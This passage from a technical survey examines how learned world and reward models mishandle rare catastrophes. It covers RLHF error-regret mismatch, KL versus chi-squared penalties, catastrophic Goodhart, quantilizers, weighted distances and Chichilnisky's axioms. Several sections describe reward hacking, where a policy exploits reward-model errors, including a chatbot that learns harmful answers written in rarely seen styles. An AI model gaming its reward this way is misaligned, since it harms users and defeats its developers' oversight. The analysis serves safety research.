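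Knowing that the truth belongs to a particular family, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean, rules out most of the strange models. Chan and colleagues prove that for a broad class of such families, the set is never wider than the confidence interval from a classic robust estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. They concede that such assumptions are often hard to justify in practice. There is little evidence to support them for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

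When data on large losses exist, the worst cases can be moderate. *Distributionally robust tail bounds* analyzes 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each above a million kroner. It fits a power-law tail to the largest 5%, estimates a radius from the data, and computes worst cases for a Wasserstein ball and for a ball from the same family as chi-squared. Both worst cases were only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95% confidence limits. The analysis had about 108 claims in the tail from which to judge the fit, whereas 1,000 safe trips along the shortcut include no large losses at all.

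## Reward learning and limits on policy change

The methods so far assume that the agent knows how bad each outcome is and is unsure only about the probabilities. For many tasks nobody can write down how bad each outcome is, so developers learn this from data. In *reward learning*, people rate or compare examples of behaviour. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, then train a policy to score well on it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful and less harmful.

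Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data, and a rare mistake can barely change that average, just as with a world model. The consequences can be worse with a reward model, because training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose a company's drivers take a safe road, which costs 10, on about half of their trips, and a slower road, which costs 20, on nearly all the others. On 1 trip in 10,000, a driver heads for a collapsed bridge, which costs 1,000,000. A reward model fitted to these trips predicts the correct cost for both roads but a cost of 0 for the bridge, which is on the shortest route. Its average error over these trips is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100, or 0.0001 as a fraction of the range of costs. A policy that minimises the predicted cost heads for the bridge on every trip, which raises the expected cost per trip from 115 to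 1,000,000.

RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which carry little information about the size of a large loss. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

exp(R(a)) / ( exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)) )

where R is the true reward. If the rewards differ by 10, people choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they differ by 1,000,000, people never choose it. Telling a moderate loss from a catastrophic one therefore takes tens of thousands of comparisons of the same pair. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, have a factor of exp(2R_max) in their error bound, where R_max is the largest reward, and they call this exponential an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

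### Error-regret mismatch

A reward model with a low average error can thus produce a policy with high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *error-regret mismatch*. The paper scales regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It calls a distribution D of training data safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below L.

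Their positive result is that any D that includes every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L

where J is a policy's expected discounted reward and ε is a fraction of the range of R. This condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible one. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, as the drivers do, the range of J is the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the condition reduces to the smallest probability times L/√2. The rarest choice in the drivers' data has probability 1 in 10,000. To keep the regret below a tenth of the range, ε has to be below 0.000007. To keep it below 10 in the original units, ε has to be below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

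The negative result takes the permitted error ε as fixed. If a policy has regret of at least L and uses only state-action pairs that make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can overrate those pairs enough to make the policy look best while staying within the permitted error. The bridge makes up 0.0001 of the data, so a permitted error of 0.001 doesn't rule out a policy that always goes there. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L (100 policies for a permitted error of 1%) and no two of them share a state-action pair, no data distribution is safe, because the data can't cover all of them well enough.

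In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will hardly appear in the training data, so the reward model can give harmful answers in that style a high score with almost no increase in its training error. The chatbot may then learn to give those answers.

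RLHF includes a penalty meant to prevent this. The penalty is β times the trained policy's KL divergence from a *base policy*, usually the language model before this stage of training. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by exp(predicted reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer with base probability p becomes as common as all the others together once its predicted reward is higher than theirs by β × ln(1/p). For p = 10⁻¹² that is only about 28β, and an error of this size on such a rare answer adds almost nothing to the average error. As p falls, the error needed grows only logarithmically, while the effect of a given error on the average shrinks in proportion to p. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are still unsafe under a KL penalty if, for every prompt, the base policy gives a low enough probability to some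 bad answer.

These worst-case theorems show that a harmful reward model with a low average error exists, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results are much stronger evidence that a low average error doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe.

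### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. This can miss errors that matter later, so some researchers compare the learned function with the true one directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such an error with a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the worst option.

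Subtracting one reward function from another is also a poor way to compare them. Doubling every reward changes no decision but may produce a large difference. A reward function with tiny values is close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses every preference. Rewards can also differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for some function Φ of the state. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best.

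Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such differences before comparing. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions from distributions that the evaluator chooses. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Using a correlation removes differences in scale.

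*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the environment's transition probabilities in the adjustment to avoid judging a learned reward function far outside its training data. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances. A STARC distance also ignores how an action's reward is split among its possible next states, as long as the expected reward stays the same. It then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

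| Distance | Differences it ignores | Proven relation to regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, potential shaping | Upper bound, relative to the size of the reward function |
| DARD | Scale, potential shaping | None |
| STARC | Scale, potential shaping, division among next states | Upper and lower bounds, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies |

The last column matters because a reward function can be very large in ways that no policy can affect. A loss that is tiny compared with the function's size may then be all the agent could have gained. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that any distance with both of STARC's bounds is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors. In 49,152 comparisons of random reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret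 was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

How much a single catastrophic transition counts depends on the weights in the comparison. Suppose EPIC samples N transitions equally often and ordinary costs have a standard deviation of 5. Two reward functions agree except that one charges an extra 1,000,000 for one transition. Ignoring the shaping adjustment, the correlation is

ρ = 1 / √( 1 + 1,000,000² / (25N) )

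The EPIC distance is therefore about 0.7 for a million transitions, 0.1 for 10¹² and 0.01 for 10¹⁴, so in a large environment the catastrophe barely affects the distance. The regret bound still holds because it includes a coverage factor K, which measures how much more often a policy may make a transition than the evaluator samples it. If the policy can make the catastrophic transition with certainty, K is at least N.

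STARC handles the rarity better because it averages each action's reward over the next states, weighted by their actual probabilities. The shortcut's catastrophe therefore correctly counts as a cost of 100. But the result depends on which probabilities the evaluator uses. Suppose the evaluator compares the true costs with a reward function that assigns no cost to the catastrophe. With only two roads, a STARC distance depends only on which road each function ranks higher. Under the true probabilities, the shortcut costs 100 by one function and 0 by the other. The safe road costs 10, so the functions rank the roads in opposite orders and the distance is as large as it can be. Under the world model's probabilities, the shortcut costs 0.1 or 0, so both functions rank it higher and the distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues point out that an evaluator can sample transitions instead of knowing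 their probabilities, but 1,000 sampled trips would probably contain no catastrophe.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

Trainers hope a KL penalty will keep the policy close to behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when it does. In the paper, the predicted reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error.

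Let Q be the distribution of predicted reward under the base policy. If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any positive ε, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) below ε. The proof constructs P by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these rewards is larger than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the mean. The increase in KL is about

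(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / Q(reward > t) )

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the required KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. The earlier example of a heavy-tailed cost worked the same way, with a huge expected cost despite a KL divergence below 0.004 nats. Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that write text one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text.

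If the reward distribution Q is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence from Q also limits the mean reward, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1, the mean can rise to at most about 1.15 at a divergence of 0.01 nats.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach any predicted reward while its true utility stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In their result, the policy only fails to improve. A catastrophe can follow if the true cost is also heavy-tailed under the base policy because, by the same theorem, a nearby policy can then have any expected cost. Even when costs are bounded, limiting the policy's change may give little protection. In the drivers' case, a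 change of 0.1 nats is enough to raise the bridge's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 2%, and 9.2 nats can make it certain.

A more encouraging theorem shows that if true utility V and reward error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, true utility rises without limit as the penalty is weakened. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose V is normally distributed, and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but has wide errors for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting ever higher scores brings average true utility back to that of the base policy. An ordinary check for bias would not detect this problem, because the errors average zero at every level of quality.

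To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under the chat model was about exp(−1,340). Using it for 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

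These tests suggest that extreme scores are unlikely to explain current problems with RLHF, but 16,000 replies provide little evidence about anything rarer than 1 in 5,000. A reward model could have a fault like the one about the bridge and still produce a normal-looking histogram. Light tails also don't guarantee independence, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall when they optimise a reward model too hard. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for RLHF's success.

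Capping rewards removes the heavy tail but can also remove the catastrophe from the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would stop considering huge gains and losses. If a developer capped every cost in the shortcut example at 1,000, the catastrophe would add only 0.1 to the shortcut's expected cost, and the agent would take the shortcut even with a perfect world model.

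### Chi-squared penalties

Newer work shows that a KL penalty can be too weak even when all rewards are bounded. Huang, Zhan and their co-authors compare how much a policy can raise an answer's probability under a KL penalty alone and with a chi-squared penalty added. With rewards between 0 and R_max and a penalty of weight β, the probability can rise by a factor of up to about exp(R_max/β) under KL alone, but only about 1 + R_max/β with the chi-squared penalty. If R_max/β is 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratios, so the penalty for a large ratio soon outweighs the reward it could bring.

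It also measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under the new policy ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × mean squared error under the base policy )

so a penalty on χ² is a penalty on how wrong the predicted reward might be. Squaring the error also gives a rare, large mistake more weight. The drivers' reward model has a root-mean-square error of 10,000, although its average error is only 100.

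Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a chi-squared penalty over a KL penalty with four possible answers and n examples from the base policy. A decent answer has a reward of ½ and a base probability of ½. Two rare answers each have a base probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth answer also has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, a KL-penalised policy with n = 10,000 and β = 0.054 gives the worthless rare answer about half of the probability. A larger β helps, but even the best β loses about 0.01 compared with always giving the decent answer, whereas the best chi-squared penalty loses about 0.0001. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no β makes the KL penalty work well.

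Their algorithm changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

The trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the base policy covers well. This excludes policies that rely on good answers the base policy rarely gives. If the base policy gives the best answer one time in a million, matching that answer takes up to a million times as much data as matching the base policy. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and rewards have to be bounded.

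### Best-of-N and quantilizers

A developer can also limit probability ratios without training. In Best-of-N sampling, the base policy produces N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, so no answer can become more than N times as likely as under the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the possible loss still grows with N, roughly as the square root of the product of N and the reward model's mean squared error. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. Their alternative samples from the chi-squared-penalised policy, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable for any method, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information.

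*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by predicted reward and picks at random, with the base policy's relative probabilities, from the top fraction q. Every action's probability is then at most 1/q times what it was. For any cost that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[cost] = Σ P(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ (P_base(a)/q) × cost(a) = E_base[cost] / q

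The cap on ratios that limits the agent here also defines CVaR, where it limits an imagined adversary. For a single decision, the bound holds however wrong the reward model and the world model are, because it uses only the actual losses from the base policy's actions.

The drivers' example shows how the methods compare. The table gives the true expected cost when drivers head for the bridge on 1 trip in 10,000, as before, and when they do so on 1 in 10 million.

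| Policy | Increase in the bridge's probability | Cost, bridge 1 in 10,000 | Cost, bridge 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers (base policy) | – | 115 | 15.1 |
| Lowest predicted cost, no limit | To certainty | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 2.2 | About 190-fold | 19,200 | 29.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 13-fold | 1,310 | 12.5 |
| Best of 7 | 7-fold | 710 | 10.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 5 | 4-fold | 410 | 10.4 |
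| Quantilizer, q = ½ | 2-fold | 210 | 10.2 |

All the limited policies except the KL penalty with β = 5 choose the safe road over the slow one at least 99% of the time. That one does so 88% of the time. (The chi-squared row uses Huang and colleagues' definition, which halves the divergence.)

In the third column, every method does worse than the drivers, because choosing the better road saves at most 10 per trip, while even doubling the bridge's probability adds 100. In the last column, most of the methods do better than the drivers, and those that limit ratios most tightly do best. So the cap is valuable when the base policy is already very safe, but it can't make a dangerous one safe. A developer therefore has to know how safe the base policy is. After 30,000 trips without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the bridge's probability below 1 in 10,000, which implies only that the bridge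 adds less than 200 to the quantilizer's expected cost.

The example is favorable to quantilizers because the good road already accounts for half of all trips. If the best plan had a base probability of 1 in a million, a quantilizer would need a q of about that size to choose it regularly, and the bound would then allow a million times the base policy's expected harm. A quantilizer with a moderate q would rarely choose such a plan.

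The bound also weakens if the agent quantilizes each action separately. Over ten steps with q = ½, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can rise by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 2, but then the agent has to rank complete plans and can't improve its choices one step at a time.

### Penalties on visited states

Penalties on single actions have a similar problem in long tasks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and the base policy leaves the road at the first step 1 time in 100 and then stays off it. A new policy always leaves the road at the first step but otherwise behaves identically. The first action adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence and later actions add nothing, so the average per step is below 0.005 nats. Yet the new policy spends almost all its time off the road, where the base policy spends only 1% of its time.

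*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalises the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions, which is about 99 in this example. The paper tests this penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, using reward functions that are known to go wrong under optimisation. In all four, penalties on visited states led to higher true reward than penalties on actions, and chi-squared was generally less sensitive than KL to the choice of β.

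A policy's action probabilities are easy to calculate, but its distribution over visited states is not, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell which of the two policies visited a state, and estimate the divergence from the network's output. If a catastrophic state is rare under both policies, the samples may not contain it, and the network can't learn how much more often the new policy visits it.

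Their guarantee also requires the predicted and true rewards to be correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their example is average speed, which works as a stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The correlation depends on how bad a catastrophe is as well as how likely it is, since a catastrophe contributes its probability times the square of its harm to the variance of the true reward. For the drivers' reward model the correlation is about −0.03, so the guarantee correctly doesn't apply. With the same error about the bridge, the correlation would reach 0.98 only if the bridge were as rare as 1 trip in a trillion. But a developer has to estimate the correlation from data, and a sample of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of not including the bridge. The reward model is right about every other trip,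 so the correlation in a sample without the bridge is exactly 1.

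## Weighting a distance by what is at stake

Most of the guarantees so far multiply a small distance by a large constant for the stakes, and evaluators usually report only the distance. The obvious remedy is to include the stakes in the distance itself. A developer who does this has to decide how bad each outcome would be before fitting the model. There is also the decision-theoretic question of how much, if at all, a very unlikely outcome should count.

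### Weighted total variation

Give every outcome x a weight ψ(x) of zero or more. Weighted total variation multiplies each difference in probability by the weight before adding them up:

TV_ψ(P, Q) = Σ ψ(x) | P(x) − Q(x) |

With every weight equal to 1, this is the L1 distance, which has no factor of one half. If the weight is the outcome's cost, the distance on the shortcut is 1,000,000 × 0.0000999 = 99.9, which equals the expected-cost gap. On the test sequence the distance is 1 − 1/n, so it doesn't tend to 0. By the dual-class rule, the distance bounds the expected-cost gap for every cost function between −ψ and ψ, even if costs have no upper limit. The ψ-weak topologies use a weight in the same way.

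Weighted total variation is stricter than a comparison of expected costs, because errors can't cancel. Suppose landslides and brake failures each cost 1,000,000. Landslides have a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a modelled probability of 1 in 10 million, and for brake failures these are reversed. The model's expected cost is exactly right, but the weighted distance is 199.8. The difference matters if the agent can have its brakes checked, because the model predicts that a check removes nearly all the danger, but it actually removes almost none.

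A weight equal to the cost also puts no penalty on a model's errors about harmless outcomes. *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models* (2026) uses a weight of the form 1 + bV(x) in its analysis of the models behind many image generators. The 1 keeps the distance at least as large as the unweighted one, and b scales the extra weight V(x).

### A weighted Pinsker inequality

Maximum likelihood reduces KL divergence, so it would be useful to have a bound on the weighted distance in terms of KL. Bolley and Villani (2005), in *Weighted Csiszár-Kullback-Pinsker inequalities and applications to transportation inequalities*, derived bounds of this kind. A simple version appears in *Universal Central Limit Theorem for non-exchangeable interacting diffusions* (2026):

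TV_ψ(P, Q)² ≤ 2 × KL(P ‖ Q) × ( E_P[ψ²] + E_Q[ψ²] )

For the proof, let r = P(x)/Q(x). Since |r − 1| = (√r + 1) × |√r − 1|, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the left side by a product of two averages under Q. The average of ψ²(√r + 1)² is at most 2(E_P[ψ²] + E_Q[ψ²]). The average of (√r − 1)² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is at most KL.

| Bound on the expected-cost gap | Shortcut | Test sequence, cost of a million |
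|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pinsker inequality × stakes | 17,200 | 2,500 |
| Weighted Pinsker inequality | 344 | 5.1 |
| The same, stopping at the Hellinger distance | 137 | 1.4 |
| True gap | 99.9 | 1.0 |

The weighted bound is so much better because it multiplies the squared cost of the catastrophe by its probability. But it uses the true probability as well as the model's, and the evaluator doesn't know the true one. Bolley and Villani's approach avoids this but adds a condition. According to *A large deviation approach to some transportation cost inequalities*, which proves a similar result with different constants, it is enough that the average of exp(a × ψ) is finite for some positive a under one of the two distributions, which can be the model. Heavy-tailed costs fail that condition, as they did for the Donsker-Varadhan bound. *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*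 (2025) replaces KL with Rényi divergences and applies the results under conditions on moments instead.

The simplest way to train a model on a weighted objective is to multiply the log loss on each training example by a weight ψ(x) for how bad the outcome was. The loss is then lowest for a model whose probabilities are proportional to ψ(x)P(x). With a weight of 1 for safe trips and 1,000,000 for a catastrophe, the best-scoring model would predict a catastrophe on 99% of trips, and a planner that used it would never take any road with a known hazard. Dividing the fitted probabilities by the weights and rescaling them corrects this.

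### Value-aware model learning

In a task with many steps, what matters about a next state s′ is the expected future cost v(s′) from there. The error that a model T̂ causes at one step is then

γ Σ ( T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a) ) v(s′)

Asadi and colleagues use this expression to show a drawback of fitting a model by maximum likelihood. By Pinsker's inequality, reducing KL reduces an upper bound on this error, but that bound depends on v only through its maximum, so the training no longer distinguishes states that matter from those that don't. If v is the same everywhere, any model has zero error, yet maximum likelihood would still need data to fit the dynamics.

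Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps v in the loss. Since nobody knows v before solving the task, the method takes a class of candidate value functions and minimises the largest squared error over the class. How much a catastrophe counts depends on the class. If the class contains every function between 0 and 1,000,000, the largest error on the shortcut is 99.9 (before discounting). If developers instead use a single v learned from 1,000 safe trips, they have probably never fitted it to the state after a catastrophe. If v happens to be 0 in that state, the value-aware error is also zero.

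### Training against the worst policy

Policies change during training, so a model that is accurate for today's policy may be wrong about tomorrow's. Dann and colleagues therefore judge a model by the policy for which it is most wrong. Writing V_π(M) for the value of policy π in reality and V_π(M̂) for its value in the model, they look for

min over M̂ of max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

This target is a compromise between stricter and weaker candidates. Matching the probabilities of whole trajectories would cover every possible reward function, but is infeasible in large environments. Matching only the value of the best policy is too weak, because the model could be arbitrarily wrong about every other policy. The paper's example is a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static is poor by KL divergence, but it predicts the value of every policy perfectly.

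Developers can't try every policy in reality, so they use two substitutes. The first is a *critic*, a second neural network that learns to tell real next states from the model's predictions. Its success measures the model's error at each step. The second is a data-gathering policy, which trains in the real environment with that error as its reward. The worst gap over all policies is provably at most a constant times the highest total error that a data-gathering policy can collect. The policy finds places where the model is wrong, the developers retrain the model on the new data, and the process repeats.

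They tested the method on five simulated control tasks whose training data under-represented situations with abrupt dynamics, such as a foot hitting the ground. In those situations, models fitted by maximum likelihood had 1.55 to 2.2 times the error of models fitted with the new method. On the pendulum task, the new method reduced the error in those situations from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have preferred the model that was worse in those situations. In a separate test, they trained new policies entirely inside the learned models. Policies trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks. Policies trained in models fitted by maximum likelihood to data from a reward-seeking policy failed on three.

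These are real gains, but correcting the shortcut would take a thousandfold improvement on one outcome. The data-gathering policy would have to travel the shortcut about 10,000 times before its first catastrophe, and its reward would then steer it towards more catastrophes. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a developer can sample freely in the real environment. Their critic also measures error by Wasserstein distance between states, so a one-centimetre error at a ledge counts no more than one in the middle of a floor.

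They also give an argument against maximum likelihood that, for rare catastrophes, counts in its favour. When probabilities vary from round to round and the model has to give a single figure, minimising KL gives the mean and minimising total variation gives the median. They construct a sequence on which a learner's excess total variation error over T rounds shrinks only as T^(−1/4) if it minimises KL, compared with T^(−1/2) if it minimises total variation directly.

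But suppose the shortcut's risk is 1 in 100 on one day in a hundred, when the ground is loose, and zero on all other days. The mean risk is 1 in 10,000 and the median is zero. A model that makes the same prediction every day has an average total variation from reality of 0.0001 if it predicts no danger, and 0.000198 if it predicts the correct average. Weighting by cost multiplies both figures by 1,000,000, so the model that predicts no danger still scores better. Comparing whole policies would expose the problem, because that model underestimates the average cost of taking the shortcut every day by 100 a trip, while the model that predicts the average gets it right.

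### Predicting the decision instead of the world

Lee and colleagues go further and drop the world model. They work with AI agents that write many candidate machine-learning programs and must choose which to run. Their *World Reward Model* takes the task and the candidates as input and outputs the probability that each would score best if run, without predicting anything about the run itself.

The main theorem is that predicting the run first can't improve on the best direct choice. The prediction is computed from the same inputs as the direct choice, so it adds no information about which program will win, however long the world model reasons. Another result is that a direct selector's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible, where ε is how far its average log loss on actual winners exceeds the minimum.

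They trained such a model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs whose test scores were known. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. When neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5% of the time. Three programming agents that used ForeCritic finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. The average scores of two agents changed by no more than 0.01, and the third's rose from 0.527 to 0.607, though with only one run on each of ten tasks.

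ForeCritic has difficulty with rare catastrophes because it learns which option wins more often. Lee and colleagues point out that this can differ from which option is better on average. A program that always scores 0.6 loses 51% of the time to one that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, although the second program averages only 0.31. The shortcut is a far more extreme case, since it beats the safe road on 9,999 trips out of 10,000. A perfect selector of this kind would therefore always choose the shortcut.

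Their framework also allows a model that predicts expected reward, which would rank the roads correctly, but they leave building one to future work. Such a model would have to learn from outcomes, and few datasets would include the catastrophe. The theorem compares the best possible selectors, not those that developers can train from limited data. A world model that represents slopes, rain and soil might predict a landslide on a road where none has ever happened, while a selector trained only on the results of past trips would have little evidence for predicting one. This difficulty hardly matters in machine-learning engineering, where a bad choice usually wastes only computing time.

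### Errors in the weights

All these methods need someone to say how bad each outcome is. If a developer rates the harm of the shortcut's catastrophe at 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, the weighted distance falls from 99.9 to 0.999, which looks negligible beside a saving of 10. An outcome that nobody has listed gets no weight. Learning the ratings from data doesn't remove the problem, because if the reward model doesn't penalize a bridge collapse, the distance will also give the collapse too little weight.

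Weights also fit a model to one purpose. Suppose a haulage company weights its model by damage to its trucks. The model may then predict accurately how often landslides hit trucks but be very wrong about landslides that only block a road. If a rescue service later uses the model to plan routes to cut-off villages, the good weighted score doesn't measure how well it predicts blocked roads. Similarly, Dann and colleagues' television becomes important if it starts showing flood warnings. A developer who expects others to reuse a model therefore has a reason to use a weight like 1 + bV, or to report an unweighted distance as well.

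Weighting also cannot make up for catastrophes missing from the data. A sample of 1,000 trips will usually contain none, and the estimated distance will then be close to zero.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

Weighting by the size of the loss treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky argues that this way of valuing risks, known as expected utility, gives rare catastrophes too little weight. In *The topology of fear* (2009), she attributes this to an axiom called *monotone continuity*, which Kenneth Arrow used in his account of rational choice.

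The axiom of monotone continuity concerns a *vanishing sequence* of events, in which each event contains the next and no state of the world belongs to all of them. An example is "the flood is higher than n metres" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose you prefer action a to action b. Change the result of either action to some fixed consequence c, however bad, only if the nth event happens. Under the axiom, you still prefer a to b when n is large enough.

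Arrow's own example was that if one cent is better than nothing, then one cent with a small enough risk of death is also better than nothing. He conceded that this may sound outrageous at first.

A *lottery* f gives a utility f(s) in each state s, and W ranks lotteries. Chichilnisky calls W insensitive to rare events if, for every pair of lotteries f and g, there is a positive threshold ε such that W ranks them in the same order however they are changed in states whose total probability is below ε. The threshold may differ from pair to pair.

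Her first theorem is that a ranking satisfies monotone continuity exactly when it is insensitive to rare events in this sense. If it were sensitive, one could reverse the ranking of some pair of lotteries by changing them on sets of ever smaller probability. One can arrange these sets into a vanishing sequence, which contradicts monotone continuity. The proof of the converse is similar.

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, had already shown that expected utility is insensitive to rare events. Suppose utilities lie between −K and K, and the expected utilities of two lotteries f and g differ by 3δ. Let ε = δ/(6K). Changing either lottery on a set of probability below ε moves its expected utility by less than 2Kε = δ/3. Changing both moves the difference by less than 2δ/3, which is too little to reverse the ranking.

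She replaces monotone continuity with its negation, which gives three axioms:

- The ranking is linear and continuous, where two lotteries count as close only if their utilities are close in almost every state.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

The notion of closeness in the first axiom is the "topology of fear". Two lotteries that differ only in a one-in-a-trillion disaster are close in Arrow's sense. In hers they are as far apart as the disaster is bad. Her second theorem says that every ranking that satisfies the axioms has the form

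W(f) = λ × (expected utility of f) + (1 − λ) × φ(f)

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The term φ depends only on what happens in events of arbitrarily small probability. When the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and f(s) settles down to a limit as s grows, φ(f) can be that limit. (Extending it to lotteries with no limit requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees such objects exist without constructing them.) Her informal version is to maximise expected utility while keeping down the worst losses in a catastrophe, as an electricity company might maximise its output while trying to avoid a blackout.

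Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, tested for this pattern by asking 50 students to compare hypothetical periods locked alone in a room. They estimated from the answers how each student valued time and probability. All the answers fitted expected utility until a period of 40 years appeared among the outcomes. After that, 52% of the students gave answers that didn't fit. This is evidence about how people choose when they imagine something terrible, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to follow expected utility.

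### Continuity or neglect?

One could reply to Chichilnisky that expected utility doesn't neglect rare events, since it multiplies their probability by the harm they cause. Her definition of "insensitive" is much weaker than the word suggests, because it allows a different ε for every pair of lotteries.

On the shortcut, the true expected costs are 100 and 10, a difference of 90, so δ = 30. K is 1,000,000, so her formula gives ε = 1 in 200,000. The catastrophe is 20 times more likely than that, so the proof doesn't justify ignoring it. On the test sequence, suppose the alternative has a certain cost of ½. The true gap is also ½ and ε is 1/(36n), while the catastrophe's probability is 1/n. However rare the catastrophe becomes, its probability stays 36 times ε, because ε falls as the stakes rise.

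The theorem establishes a form of continuity. For any fixed advantage and any fixed catastrophe, some probability of the catastrophe is low enough to make the risk worth taking. This is different from neglecting rare catastrophes, which would require a single threshold below which a probability is ignored in every comparison. Expected utility has no such threshold. If two roads are identical except that one has a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, expected utility ranks the other road higher.

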